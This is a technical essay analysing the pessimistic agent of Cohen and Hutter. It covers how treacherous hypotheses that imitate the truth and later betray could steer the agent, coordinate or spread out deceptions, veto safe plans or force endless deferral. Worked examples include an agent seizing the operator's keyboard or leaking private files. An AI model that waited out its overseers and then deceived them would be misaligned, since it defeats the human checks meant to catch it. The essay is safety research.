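Cohen described a similar process in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Hypotheses in that learner are models of the human it imitates, so the true model gives the correct probabilities of the human's actions. He expected ordinary data to eliminate most rivals quickly. He guessed that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true model would fail to predict a given paragraph of text. Once the only remaining models with more prior weight were deliberate imitators, the true model's weight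 would be roughly the ratio of correct models to treacherous ones.

After a warm-up, the choice of β therefore depends mainly on the weight of the malign imitators relative to the true model. If this ratio is R and no other models remain, the true model has weight 1/(1 + R), and it is guaranteed to stay in the considered set if 1 − β is no larger than that. For R = 9, β = 0.9 is enough, but for R = 2¹⁰⁰, 1 − β has to be about 10⁻³⁰ or smaller.

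### The dispute over the weight of malign hypotheses

In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under a prior based on program length, this takes a difference of only 100 bits. If a model of a human is a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one ten-billionth of its length, and Christiano wouldn't be surprised if an honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. He added that if one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, probably around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous programs are shorter than the honest one, since adding useless bits to the first creates variants.

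Vanessa Kosoy first thought that such a high ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation, since that hypothesis would explain the data so much better than ordinary physics. We would then have much bigger problems than AI risk. Christiano replied that this follows only if the prior written into a machine closely matches what people really believe. A machine's simplified prior may favour a hypothesis that people have good reason to reject.

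Kosoy later withdrew her argument because of *bridge rules*, the parts of a hypothesis that specify where in its simulated world to read off the observations. An honest program has to spell out that location among countless others. A malign program can specify it more briefly, because its simulated beings look for places where a manipulated prediction would have a large effect, and the agent's situation is one of them.

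Kosoy then proposed a different prior, which scores physics by the length of its description and bridge rules by how easy they are to compute. Under this prior, a malign hypothesis would gain nothing from a short description of the location. Christiano worried that an attacker might still exploit other faults in the prior, such as an unsuitable choice of programming language. Kosoy answered that most such faults would affect the malign and true hypotheses about equally.

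Cohen took the opposite view of the ratio. His best guess was that a treacherous model needs more bits than an honest one, because it has to compute the correct prediction to imitate it and also decide when to deviate. He argued that the part that computes the correct prediction would be an honest model by itself, and that it must be shorter than the whole.

Christiano answered that a part of a program can be longer than the program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. For example, a few lines of code can write a program that contains a billion digits of π. If a human is compressible in this way, the shortest treacherous model may contain no compact honest model to extract. It might instead contain reasoning that produces a model of the human. Cohen could reply that an honest program can use the same reasoning, but Christiano regarded that step as the central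 problem. If it always worked, he said, the simplest model would already be honest and nobody would need a special safeguard. Cohen accepted this. He said his main view was that the simplest model would be honest, and that he worked on safeguards in case he was wrong.

Cohen and Hutter returned to the question in their 2025 paper on imitation learning, where they call Christiano's case the Cartesian Demon Argument. In their version, simulated beings broadcast observations from a random world that is important and exploitable, hoping that somebody outside is trying to predict those observations. Cohen and Hutter compare this hypothesis with one that leaves out the beings and samples directly from the same distribution over worlds. They claim the direct hypothesis is much simpler. If so, a predictor would prefer it, and it contains nobody who might switch to false predictions.

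The same comparison answers the point about bridge rules. The beings also have to pick the right location within the world they choose. A program that samples important locations directly gets the same saving that the beings get by concentrating on them. Cohen and Hutter add that the beings must be willing to spend resources on a scheme whose success they can never verify. They also say that if the demon hypothesis were the simpler one, we should believe it about our own lives, an argument much like the one Kosoy withdrew.

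Their reply shows that a malign program has no advantage merely because it singles out important places, but it doesn't show which program is shorter. The direct hypothesis must define an important and exploitable world, while the malign one can state the laws of a universe whose inhabitants work out the definition. Christiano's point about short programs that generate long ones also applies here, and neither side has calculated the lengths. The claim that malign hypotheses can only make the agent cautious therefore depends on a ratio nobody knows, unless the designers set β high enough for the worst plausible value. That choice would also affect how often the agent defers.

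### Deceptive models that wait together

The ratio matters even more if malign hypotheses coordinate. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described such a case in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose several deceptive models each start with more weight than the true model. They all make the same predictions as the true model until they hold so much weight that the learner no longer considers it. Then they all make false predictions at the same time, and no model still under consideration makes a different prediction.

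Cohen doubted that the simulated agents in these models would stick to such a plan, because they can't influence one another and each has only one chance to deceive. An agent that deceives early benefits from the others' patience as much as a patient agent does, so it has no reason to wait for their sake. Hubinger replied that models whose agents deceive early would be caught and lose weight, leaving the patient ones. Another commenter suggested that an agent might prefer a different deceptive model's success to the end of the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, because most agents would find little of value in a world arranged by somebody else.

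His main answer was that, by the martingale argument, the inverse of the true model's weight doesn't rise on average, so he couldn't see how waiting would push the true model out. He said the true model would never be dropped if α was low enough, and that it wouldn't take very long to be dropped if α was too high.

In the pessimistic agent, however, the true model can drop out even while its weight is rising. Let β be 0.85, and suppose two deceptive models have weights of 0.0045 each, the true model has 0.001, and the other 0.99 is spread over models lighter than the true one. At first the agent considers the three heaviest models and many of the lighter ones. Once ordinary evidence has eliminated the lighter models, the deceptive ones have 0.45 each and the true model has 0.1. The deceptive models' combined weight of 0.9 exceeds β, so the agent stops considering the true model, although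 its weight has grown a hundredfold. The bound doesn't rule this out, because (1 − β)/w(μ) is 150 here, which is too large to rule out anything.

Cohen's answer still applies to the timing. Once the light models have gone, further waiting has no effect because the remaining weights keep their proportions. Setting β to 0.95 would keep the true model in the set permanently. Hubinger's scenario is therefore a danger when the designers set β too low for the ratio, but when β is high, waiting alone doesn't let the deceptive models push the true model out of the set.

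A third commenter worked through a larger case for the imitation learner, with 10¹⁰ models of equal weight. One is the true model, and each of the others contains a planner with its own goal. The human has a hammer and will smash the machine at the first sign of misbehaviour, so every planner imitates the human until the human is distracted. Then all the planners choose the same action, which kills the human. With α at 10⁻⁴, the learner considers only 10,000 models, and there is a one in a million chance that the true model is among them. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the learner considers every model, finds that they disagree and asks the human what to do.

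Cohen said that models lose weight once they are wrong, but in this case the human is dead by then. The learner's later requests get no response, so it comes to favour models that predict no response. The pessimistic agent would do better if all the models had exactly equal weight, because at β = 0.9999 it would consider all but about one in ten thousand of them. But if every malign model had slightly more weight than the true one, the true model would rank last and would stay in the set only if 1 − β were about 10⁻¹⁰ or less.

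### If no hypothesis is true

All these calculations assume realizability, meaning that the true model is among the hypotheses. If it is not, w(μ) is 0 and no choice of β gives any protection. A very large class of hypotheses makes the assumption easier to accept, but for the precedent theorem the true model must also fall within the limits on time and memory. These limits restrict how time and memory use grow as the history gets longer, so a model can need an enormous amount of computation at every step and still qualify.

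One objection is that an agent can't contain a complete model of a world that includes the agent. Cohen answers, in the post on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that the agent doesn't need one. As long as its computer keeps working, a model of everything outside the computer is just as true for the agent's purposes, and that model doesn't have to include the agent.

Practical systems face a harder problem because they can't search every program. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Hubinger similarly said that neural network training usually finds one easily reached model, whether or not a correct one exists elsewhere. Training several networks and comparing them would help only if one were right whenever the others were wrong, and another commenter warned that networks trained in similar ways may share errors. Cohen agreed,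 and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

Kosoy has worked on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that aims to avoid assuming realizability. A hypothesis in this theory can leave out the parts of the world that the agent can't model. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. The true world only has to fit one of these partial descriptions.

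Both approaches choose the policy with the best worst case, but for different reasons. As Kosoy explained to Cohen, Cohen's agent uses pessimism to avoid traps (mistakes it can't undo) and assumes that one of its models is true. Infra-Bayesianism deals with the possibility that none of the agent's models is true, and largely leaves traps as a separate problem. Cohen agreed that the two methods pick actions in similar ways but that their theorems establish very different things, and Kosoy thought there might be a way to merge them.

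## Steering the agent by condemning the alternatives

If the designers have chosen β well and the true model never leaves the considered set, a malign hypothesis can't make the agent overrate any plan, but it can still make the agent underrate some. The agent takes whichever plan has the highest estimate, with no fixed standard that a plan must meet, so lowering some estimates and leaving others alone can change which plan it chooses. The new choice need not be more careful, although the claim that malign hypotheses only cause caution assumes it will be.

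In the example with three actions, A gives a reward of 0.8, B gives 0.9 and C gives 0.5, and the mentor takes A. Let β be 0.9, and let the true model have weight 0.3 and the malign hypothesis 0.7, so that the agent considers both. The malign hypothesis now *condemns* A and B, meaning that it falsely predicts low rewards for them, but it predicts C's reward correctly.

| Action | True model | Malign hypothesis | Pessimistic value |
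|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent takes C, the worst of the three, and seldom asks for help. Y is 0.5. When the agent draws the true model, X is 0.8, and the gap of 0.3 leads it to defer with probability 0.15. When it draws the malign hypothesis, X is 0.1 and it doesn't defer. It draws the true model with probability 0.3, so it defers on 0.3 × 0.15 = 4.5 per cent of its decisions.

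While the agent takes C, it receives the 0.5 that both models predict, so their weights don't change. The malign hypothesis's false prediction about A goes untested until the mentor gets a turn, takes A and receives 0.8, which eliminates the hypothesis. On average this takes about 22 steps.

The malign hypothesis has to be right about C, because a prediction of 0.4 or 0.6 would fail at the first reward. Its false predictions all concern actions that the agent then avoids. They don't have to be extreme, since predicting 0.49 for A and B would also put C on top. If rewards are random, a hypothesis with milder false predictions lasts longer. Suppose each action yields a reward of 1 or 0, with the same averages as before. A hypothesis that gives A and B a 10 per cent chance of yielding 1 drops out of the considered set after the mentor has acted about three times on average, compared with about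 sixteen times for one that gives them a 49 per cent chance.

The deferral rule limits the loss. If the malign hypothesis steers the agent to an action worth v, the agent loses 0.8 − v per step compared with the mentor, and its chance of deferring is 0.3 × (0.8 − v)/2. A worse action therefore makes deferral more likely. With fixed rewards, the expected total loss before the mentor exposes the false prediction is at most 2/0.3, or about 6.7, for any v. But this bound covers only reward, and one irreversible action can do its damage before the agent next defers.

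### The veto

Any model in the considered set, however small its weight, can hold down a plan's value, which amounts to a veto. Suppose β is 0.95, the true model has a weight of 0.93 and a malign hypothesis has 0.07. The true model's weight is below β, so the agent considers both. If the malign hypothesis predicts 0.1 for B and the truth about A and C, the agent takes A. An agent that averaged the two predictions by weight would value B at 0.844 and take it.

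The post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* objects in general to minimums of this kind, for an agent that is unsure which utility function is right. It argues that designers need a good reason to expect a minimum to work, and that if they have one, they can build it into a weighted average, which can also trade that advantage off against other gains. In the example, an average weighs a 7 per cent chance that B is poor against a 93 per cent chance that it is good. But an average also gives some weight to false promises of high reward, which the minimum is meant to prevent.

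A higher β lets hypotheses with less weight block plans. If the designers must set 1 − β to 10⁻⁵ to protect the true model, every other hypothesis with at least that much weight can also block plans.

Cohen and Hutter rely on a veto to keep the agent from seizing the operator's keyboard, since the model that equates reward with the operator's satisfaction gives that plan a low value. In the post introducing the agent, Cohen guesses that this protection needs a much lower β than the precedent theorem does. However, a low value deters the agent only if some other plan has a higher one.

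Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 under both the keyboard model and the satisfaction model, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model. The agent prefers to work. Now suppose there is also a malign hypothesis that predicts 0.05 for work and 0.1 for seizing the keyboard. If this hypothesis has a weight of 0.7, the other two have 0.15 each, and β is 0.9, the agent considers all three and prefers to seize the keyboard, which it values at 0.1. If the mentor would work honestly, the agent defers on 9 per cent of such decisions and seizes the keyboard on the rest.

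Vetoes are safer in a design that always falls back on something harmless. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* describes an AI that acts only if, under every utility function in its set, the expected utility of acting is at least as high as that of shutting down immediately. If the set contains both a utility function and its negative, the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down. The pessimistic agent can fall back on its mentor, but it is required to defer only if the best pessimistic value is exactly 0. As long as one plan keeps a positive value, vetoing all the others amounts to choosing that plan.

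Several hypotheses can steer the agent together, for example if one condemns A and another condemns B. The algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix makes such combinations more powerful, because it picks the worst model again at each future step. Suppose one hypothesis predicts rewards of 0.9 and then 0.1 for a two-step plan, and another predicts 0.1 and then 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the plan averages 0.5 under either hypothesis, so the agent in the theorems values it at 0.5. The algorithm takes the lower prediction at each step and gets 0.1. An agent using the algorithm would therefore prefer a plan that gives 0.3 at each step under both hypotheses, although both rank that plan lower.

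### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose the weights are again 0.3 and 0.7, with β at 0.9, but the malign hypothesis condemns only B, which the mentor never takes. It predicts 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C. The agent takes A, so Y is 0.8. X is also 0.8 under either model, so the agent never defers. The malign hypothesis is wrong only about B, which the agent never takes either, so every reward matches both models' predictions and the weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7 for ever.

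This outcome is consistent with everything Cohen and Hutter prove about performance. The agent does as well as its mentor, it doesn't keep asking for help, and the models it considers give matching predictions about what follows from its actual behaviour. But it forgoes the extra 0.1 at every step. In general, such lies can deprive the agent of everything it might have gained beyond its mentor's level.

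Cohen and Hutter write that the design's key value is that the agent could plausibly outperform some mentors by a wide margin, since an imitation learner could also be expected to match the mentor. As a guide, they ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what they have observed. Their hesitant answer is "very often". But an agent with β = 0.99 judges likelihood by its own posterior. If at least 1 per cent of the weight is on a malign hypothesis under which none of the patterns the mentor has missed are real, the agent can't rely on any of them.

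A mentor who occasionally takes B will eventually show that the prediction about B is false, but this may take a long time. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor takes B with probability p and A otherwise. Under the true model, the mentor's policy is worth 0.8 + 0.1p, so the gap is 0.1p. The agent defers with probability 0.3 × 0.05p = 0.015p, and the mentor then takes B with probability p. The average wait for the mentor to take B is therefore 1/(0.015p²) steps, which is about 6,700 if p = 0.1 and about 670,000 if p = 0.01.

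A malign hypothesis can also make the agent abandon a plan it already uses, because a world-model's predictions may depend on the whole history. One hypothesis might predict a reward of 0.9 for B for the first thousand steps and 0.1 after that. The agent takes B a thousand times, then switches to A just as the hypothesis starts to be wrong. The thousand good rewards are not evidence against the malign hypothesis, because it predicted them as accurately as the true model did.

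An untested false prediction also doesn't always push the agent back to what its mentor does. Suppose there is a fourth action, D, which gives a reward of 0.85 but copies the operators' private files to a public server, and the reward doesn't reflect this harm. With only the true model, the agent would take B for 0.9. If the malign hypothesis falsely predicts a low reward for B and is accurate about the other actions, the agent takes D. Y is then 0.85, above the mentor's 0.8, so the agent never defers. The malign hypothesis has permanently steered the agent to a harmful action, even though the agent still outperforms its mentor.

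### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) had already studied how a false threat can keep an agent on a fixed course. It examines AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments and no mentor, and it follows the plan with the highest average reward rather than the highest worst-case reward. For any computable policy π and any small number ε, Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow π.

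1. They add a special environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the special environment gives zero reward for ever.
2. The special environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2. (These weights may add up to less than 1.)
3. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations and rewards. Their shares of the posterior therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
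4. Departing from π earns 0 in the special environment and at most 1 in the mixture, so on average it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
5. AIXI therefore follows π whenever the ordinary mixture values π at more than ε.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI would stick to a policy that it expects to be worth 0.02, however good the alternatives are. In a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep choosing any option with a nonzero expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can make AIXI keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

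Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception in the prediction task. It succeeds because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". When π predicts wrongly, following π gives no reward, so the agent loses no immediate reward by departing from it. The agent in the example with A and B also cares only about the next reward, but the lie about B works on it because A gives a reward of 0.8 every time.

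*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof in which every environment has a twin that behaves the same under π but punishes any departure from it. The twin of the true model is the guard model for the event "someone departs from π". Cohen and Hutter's safety proof therefore depends on the same device that makes AIXI dogmatic.

A hypothesis needs a lot of weight to steer an averaging agent by condemning the alternatives. Suppose it correctly predicts the value v of one policy and predicts zero for all others, and the best alternative is actually worth 0.9. An averaging agent sticks to the first policy only if the hypothesis has a weight above 1 − v/0.9, which is 11 per cent for v = 0.8, 44 per cent for v = 0.5 and 89 per cent for v = 0.1. For a pessimistic agent with β = 0.99, a weight of 1 per cent is enough in all three cases, and the hypothesis can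 predict any value below v for the alternatives.

This difference also affects how strange the prior has to be. A universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Leike and Hutter say the languages behind their dogmatic priors should count as unnatural. A pessimistic agent can have the same problem even with a natural language. If checking for departures from π takes ten bits, the punishing twin starts with about a thousandth of the true model's weight. The twin would hardly affect an averaging agent. But if the true model has a weight of 0.5, the twin has about 0.0005, so a pessimistic agent with β = 0.9999 must consider it.

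Unlike AIXI, the pessimistic agent has a way out through its mentor, because it keeps deferring while the mentor does better. The less weight a malign hypothesis has, the more likely the agent is to draw the true model. A malign hypothesis with 1 per cent of the weight can steer the agent to C at β = 0.99, but the agent then defers on 15 per cent of its decisions and is misled for only about seven steps on average.

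### Why the agent can't simply explore

An agent that acts on hopeful predictions soon finds out which ones are false. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) defines an agent that follows the plan with the highest value under any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. In the simplest case, the world is deterministic and the true model is one of finitely many hypotheses. If the most hopeful hypothesis mispredicts the results of its own plan, the agent drops it. Otherwise, the agent gets the predicted rewards, which are at least as good as the best the true model allows. With ten hypotheses and γ = 0.9, the agent's value is more than 0.1 below the best possible on at most about 230 steps.

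In the three-action example, this agent would believe the true model's prediction of 0.9 for B, take B, and immediately find that the malign hypothesis was wrong about it. But it would take C if a malign hypothesis predicted 1 for C. Pessimism prevents that mistake, but it also means the agent never checks whether B is as bad as the malign hypothesis predicts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to remedy dogmatic priors. A Thompson-sampling agent draws a model from its posterior and follows that model's best plan for a while. With a weight of 0.3 on the true model, it would take B within about three draws on average. The pessimistic agent also draws a world-model at every step, but uses it only to estimate what the mentor would earn, so the draw never leads the agent to try B itself.

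Exploring enough to rule out every such lie is dangerous in a world with irreversible mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can't rule out that some neglected option has become the best one. They assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal rewards for ever. Under the stronger version of the guarantee, any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself.

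Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. This makes exploration safer, but the agent would still learn nothing about B from a mentor who always takes A.

### The limits on steering

The floor on true value prevents a malign hypothesis from getting the agent to choose a plan whose true value is 0, since Y would then be 0 and the agent would defer. But the agent can still choose a plan worth only 0.01 if the malign hypothesis predicts a value of 0 for every other plan.

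Guard models set a stricter limit, because condemning the alternatives can't make the agent the first to take C while the guard model for "someone takes C" is in its set. Suppose nobody has ever taken C, and the malign hypothesis has a weight of 0.7, the true model 0.27, and the guard model 0.03. The malign hypothesis again predicts 0.1 for A and B and 0.5 for C. At β = 0.9, the agent leaves out the guard model and takes C. At β = 0.98, it considers all three models, and the pessimistic value of C is 0. The agent then defers about one time in ten and otherwise takes A or B.

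If nobody has taken B either, a guard model for B may also be in the set. The agent would then avoid B anyway, so a malign hypothesis that condemns B has no further effect. A false prediction about an untried action therefore matters mainly when β is high enough for the set to include the malign hypothesis but too low for it to include the action's guard model.

Within these limits, a malign hypothesis can still deprive the agent of gains beyond its mentor's level and steer it towards worse actions that have a precedent. The precedent may come from very different circumstances. For example, the mentor may once have switched off a cooling pump for maintenance while the plant was idle. That would remove the guard model for "someone switches off the pump", and the one for switching it off while the plant is running may have too little weight to be in the considered set. A malign hypothesis could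 then steer the agent into switching off the pump by condemning every plan that keeps it on.

The mentor could disprove the false prediction about B by taking B once, but it would have to suspect that B was worth trying, and the agent is most useful where its mentor has no such suspicion. The mentor would also have to be confident that B was safe, because taking B would eliminate the guard model that keeps the agent from being the first to take it.

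## Forcing the agent to defer until it is useless

A malign hypothesis that predicts bad outcomes for some plans steers the agent towards the others. If, for every plan, at least one of the models the agent considers predicts a bad outcome, the agent defers to its mentor, which is the caution that the claim about malign hypotheses predicts. An agent that always defers does no more harm than its mentor, but it also does no work of its own. How long malign hypotheses can keep the agent deferring depends on what it learns about them each time it defers.

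### Condemning every action

The zero condition makes the agent defer when Y, the best pessimistic value, is 0. A single hypothesis that predicts no reward for any action would trigger it, but so would several that each predict no reward for a different action, if together they cover every action. Suppose there are three actions, the true model has a weight of 0.7, and three malign hypotheses have 0.1 each. Each malign hypothesis predicts that a different action leads to zero reward forever and is right about the other two. At β = 0.95, the agent considers all four models.

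| Action | True model | Condemns A | Condemns B | Condemns C | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that averaged these predictions would value B at 0.81 and take it. The pessimistic agent values every action at 0 and defers. Without the hypothesis that predicts 0 for C, it would value C at 0.5 and usually take it, so here an extra malign hypothesis makes the agent ask for help instead of choosing badly.

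Longer plans don't require more hypotheses. There are infinitely many policies, but each begins with one of a finite number of actions. If a model predicts that reward will be zero forever after some action, every policy that begins with that action has a pessimistic value of 0.

### What a forced deferral costs

Rewards are never negative, so a policy is worth exactly 0 under a model only if the model assigns probability 1 to zero reward at this step and every later one. Mild false predictions can steer the agent and survive a few unlucky observations, but they can't meet the zero condition. So when the agent defers and the mentor takes A, the reward of 0.8 eliminates the hypothesis that ruled out any reward from A.

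The other two hypotheses survive because nobody took B or C. At the next step every remaining model predicts 0.8 for A, so the agent takes A without asking the mentor. The three hypotheses have forced one deferral in total. A false prediction about B remains, and it keeps the agent from doing better than its mentor.

To force another deferral, a different hypothesis must predict a bad outcome from A at a later step. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.9 and a hundred malign hypotheses have 0.001 each. Each malign hypothesis predicts correctly until a different one of the first hundred steps, then predicts zero reward forever, whatever anyone does. If the agent cares only about the next reward and β is 0.9995, it considers every remaining hypothesis. It defers a hundred times, and each deferral eliminates one hypothesis and earns 0.1 less than taking B would. After that, the agent takes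 B on its own.

At β = 0.85, the agent would consider only the true model and take B from the start. With the higher β, a hundred hypotheses that together hold a tenth of the weight can make it defer on every decision for a hundred steps. Those deferrals could also be spread over a century, since a hypothesis loses no weight while it predicts correctly.

### Every step is new under some description

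This doesn't require malign hypotheses. For every number n, "step n is reached" is an event that has never happened before step n. The guard model for this event copies the true model until the event happens and predicts zero reward afterwards. At step n every action completes the event, so if the guard is in the considered set, Y is 0 and the agent defers. The reward that follows eliminates this guard, but the next step has another.

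Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by its *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at exactly that moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. A program can always count to step n and halt, so the stopping complexity of step n is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant, which sets a minimum novelty for each step.

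Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.9 and the fixed cost is ten bits. The guard for step n then has a weight of at least

0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ / (n × (log₂(n + 1))²).

With 1 − β = 10⁻⁶, this is enough to force the agent to defer on each of the first 33 steps. With 1 − β = 10⁻⁹, the agent must defer on more than the first 5,600. It can also be forced to defer on later steps whose numbers have short descriptions, such as step one million.

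A guard also lowers Y before its step arrives. If γ is 0.9, a guard that predicts rewards will stop in ten steps reduces B's value from 0.9 to about 0.59. When the agent draws the true model, the mentor's value of 0.8 is 0.21 higher, and the agent defers about one time in ten.

In the post announcing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen notes that a more pessimistic agent makes more observations before it starts acting. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah summarizes the worry that the agent may always defer if β is high enough for people to trust it.

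### Why deferral fades

The agent can't keep deferring at a steady rate forever, whatever the malign hypotheses predict. Cohen and Hutter's Limited Querying corollary states that the probability of deferring tends to 0, with probability 1, as long as the true model and the mentor's policy have positive prior weight.

The proof handles the zero condition separately. Y is 0 only finitely many times, because the considered models' predictions about the agent's actual behaviour come to match the true model's, and true rewards stay above a fixed positive amount.

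The remaining deferrals happen because X, the mentor's value in the sampled models, exceeds Y + Z. Each posterior weight converges to a limit, and Cohen and Hutter prove that these limits add up to 1. A finite list of pairs of a world-model and a mentor-model therefore eventually holds as much of the joint posterior as one likes, say 99.9 per cent. Pairs outside the list then cause at most about one deferral in a thousand steps.

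A pair on the list can't keep predicting a clear advantage for the mentor, because the deferrals this causes would eventually raise Y or eliminate the pair. So X ends up at most slightly above Y, and the positive noise Z rarely falls within such a small gap. The same argument holds for 99.99 per cent and every higher share, so the probability of deferring eventually falls below any given level.

The agent can defer infinitely many times even if its probability of deferring tends to 0. If that probability were 1/t at step t, the agent would defer about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and this average would grow without limit. Shah says in a comment that the agent queries finitely many times, but the corollary doesn't prove this.

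### Why there is no rate

The corollary also doesn't specify how long the agent takes to become independent. The proof relies on the agent following the mentor for many steps in a row, and the guaranteed chance of this is only a small probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

This can be very slow when a malign hypothesis falsely predicts high rewards for following the mentor. Suppose the true model and a malign hypothesis each have a weight of 0.5, the agent considers both, and γ is 0.9. The malign hypothesis predicts the true rewards, except that after three A's in a row every later reward will be 1. The pessimistic agent ignores this prediction when planning and takes B, which is worth 0.9. But when it draws the malign hypothesis, it values the mentor's habit of taking A at about 0.95, so it sometimes defers. It defers on just over 1 per cent of steps, and three deferrals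 in a row are much rarer. The agent needs about 285,000 steps on average to find out that the prediction is false.

Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they knew of none on performance in fully general environments. *Regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, can't be bounded there because of traps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give an example with two actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent with no further information can't tell which is which, and it gets only one try.

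Another obstacle is that confidence that rewards will never be zero can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen state this for the Solomonoff prior and credit the point to Cohen and Hutter. It stems from the halting problem, which is that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop. For every short program, there is a model that runs it alongside the world and predicts zero reward once the program stops. The model's weight depends on the program's length, not its running time.

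No general method can calculate how many steps it takes for the remaining doubt to fall below a given level. By that point, every sufficiently short program that will ever stop must have stopped, since otherwise its guard would still have more weight than all the remaining doubt. If we could calculate the number of steps, we could decide whether a program ever stops by running it for that long, which is impossible in general.

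Most of this doubt concerns the distant future, which matters little to an agent that discounts future reward. With γ = 0.9, a guard whose moment is a hundred steps away lowers a plan's value by at most 0.00003. An agent becomes confident about the near future much sooner, which lets Ebtekar and Cohen bound the deferrals in their own design. But in the 2020 agent, a guard with enough weight still forces a deferral when its moment comes, and nobody can calculate from β when the last such deferral will happen.

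### A question for every hypothesis

Malign hypotheses can multiply deferrals by misleading the agent at different times. In 2021, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described the extreme case for the learner that imitates a human. The learner has N hypotheses about the human, only one of them true, and faces N decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses support the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false hypothesis differs from the rest and predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic.

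With N = 4, the hypotheses split three to one on the first decision. The three are right if the decision is ordinary, but if it is the dangerous one, only the true hypothesis is right. The learner doesn't know which kind of decision it is, so it has to ask. Cohen pointed out that the later decisions aren't quite symmetrical, since some hypotheses will have failed by then, but he accepted the conclusion and said the bound he had proved was worse.

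If the N hypotheses start with equal weight, the true one has prior probability p = 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/p. Christiano thought p was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a model of a human, which would allow far more questions than anyone could answer. The hundred hypotheses that each forced one deferral affect the pessimistic agent in the same way.

Cohen called the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. Ordinary observations eliminate many hypotheses at once. If each answer removes half of the false ones, eliminating 2¹⁰⁰ of them takes only about a hundred questions, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/p. This phase might end once the only serious rivals left were models that can predict correctly but err on purpose, each at a different time. After that, the number of further questions would grow at most linearly with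 the ratio of malign to true weight, which Cohen considered bearable.

Christiano answered that the logarithmic phase must end if there are any treacherous models, and that a theorem would have to cover what follows. He thought linear growth with the ratio would be unworkable if the ratio was as high as he feared. Cohen agreed that his argument about the first phase needed formalizing, but feared that this would mean restating his English claim in mathematics and calling it an assumption. Kosoy sketched an algorithm that settled the count to Christiano's satisfaction for deterministic humans, though the count still grows with the ratio.

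Cohen later noticed that the number of questions the agent has to ask its mentor depends on how many malign models there are rather than on their weight. A single model with a thousand times the weight of the true one takes only one question to expose, while a thousand models that each slightly outweigh the true one can take a thousand questions if they err at different times.

### Whether the betrayals would be spread out

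Cohen expected many of the betrayals to coincide, because acting on a false prediction would affect the world more at some moments than at others. If many simulated agents choose the same moment, one answer from the human exposes them all. Spreading the betrayals out would wear down the human's willingness to answer, but the benefit would go to the agents that betray last, so no agent has a reason of its own to go early.

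Christiano thought self-interest would be enough to make the simulated agents spread out over different moments. If the learner is 99.99 per cent certain to ask the mentor at the best moment, they do better to choose a quieter one with less chance of discovery. Cohen compared the simulated agents to firms that compete until nobody makes a profit. Christiano replied that firms with many countries to choose from wouldn't all sell in the one where competition had removed the profit.

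He then estimated the danger by supposing that the human will answer a billion questions and that there are a billion competent treacherous models. If the learner left any of the billion best opportunities unguarded, some model could exploit it, so the damage should be at least as bad as betrayal at the billionth-best opportunity.

Cohen objected that the learner doesn't choose in advance which moments to guard. It sees the models' predictions first and asks the human whenever they disagree. As long as the learner still considers the true model, a betrayal at any moment triggers a question. A simulated agent that understands this can only nudge the learner between actions the human might take anyway, or wait. Waiting helps only if other simulated agents use up the human's patience and the operators "quietly increase alpha", which is equivalent to lowering β in the pessimistic agent.

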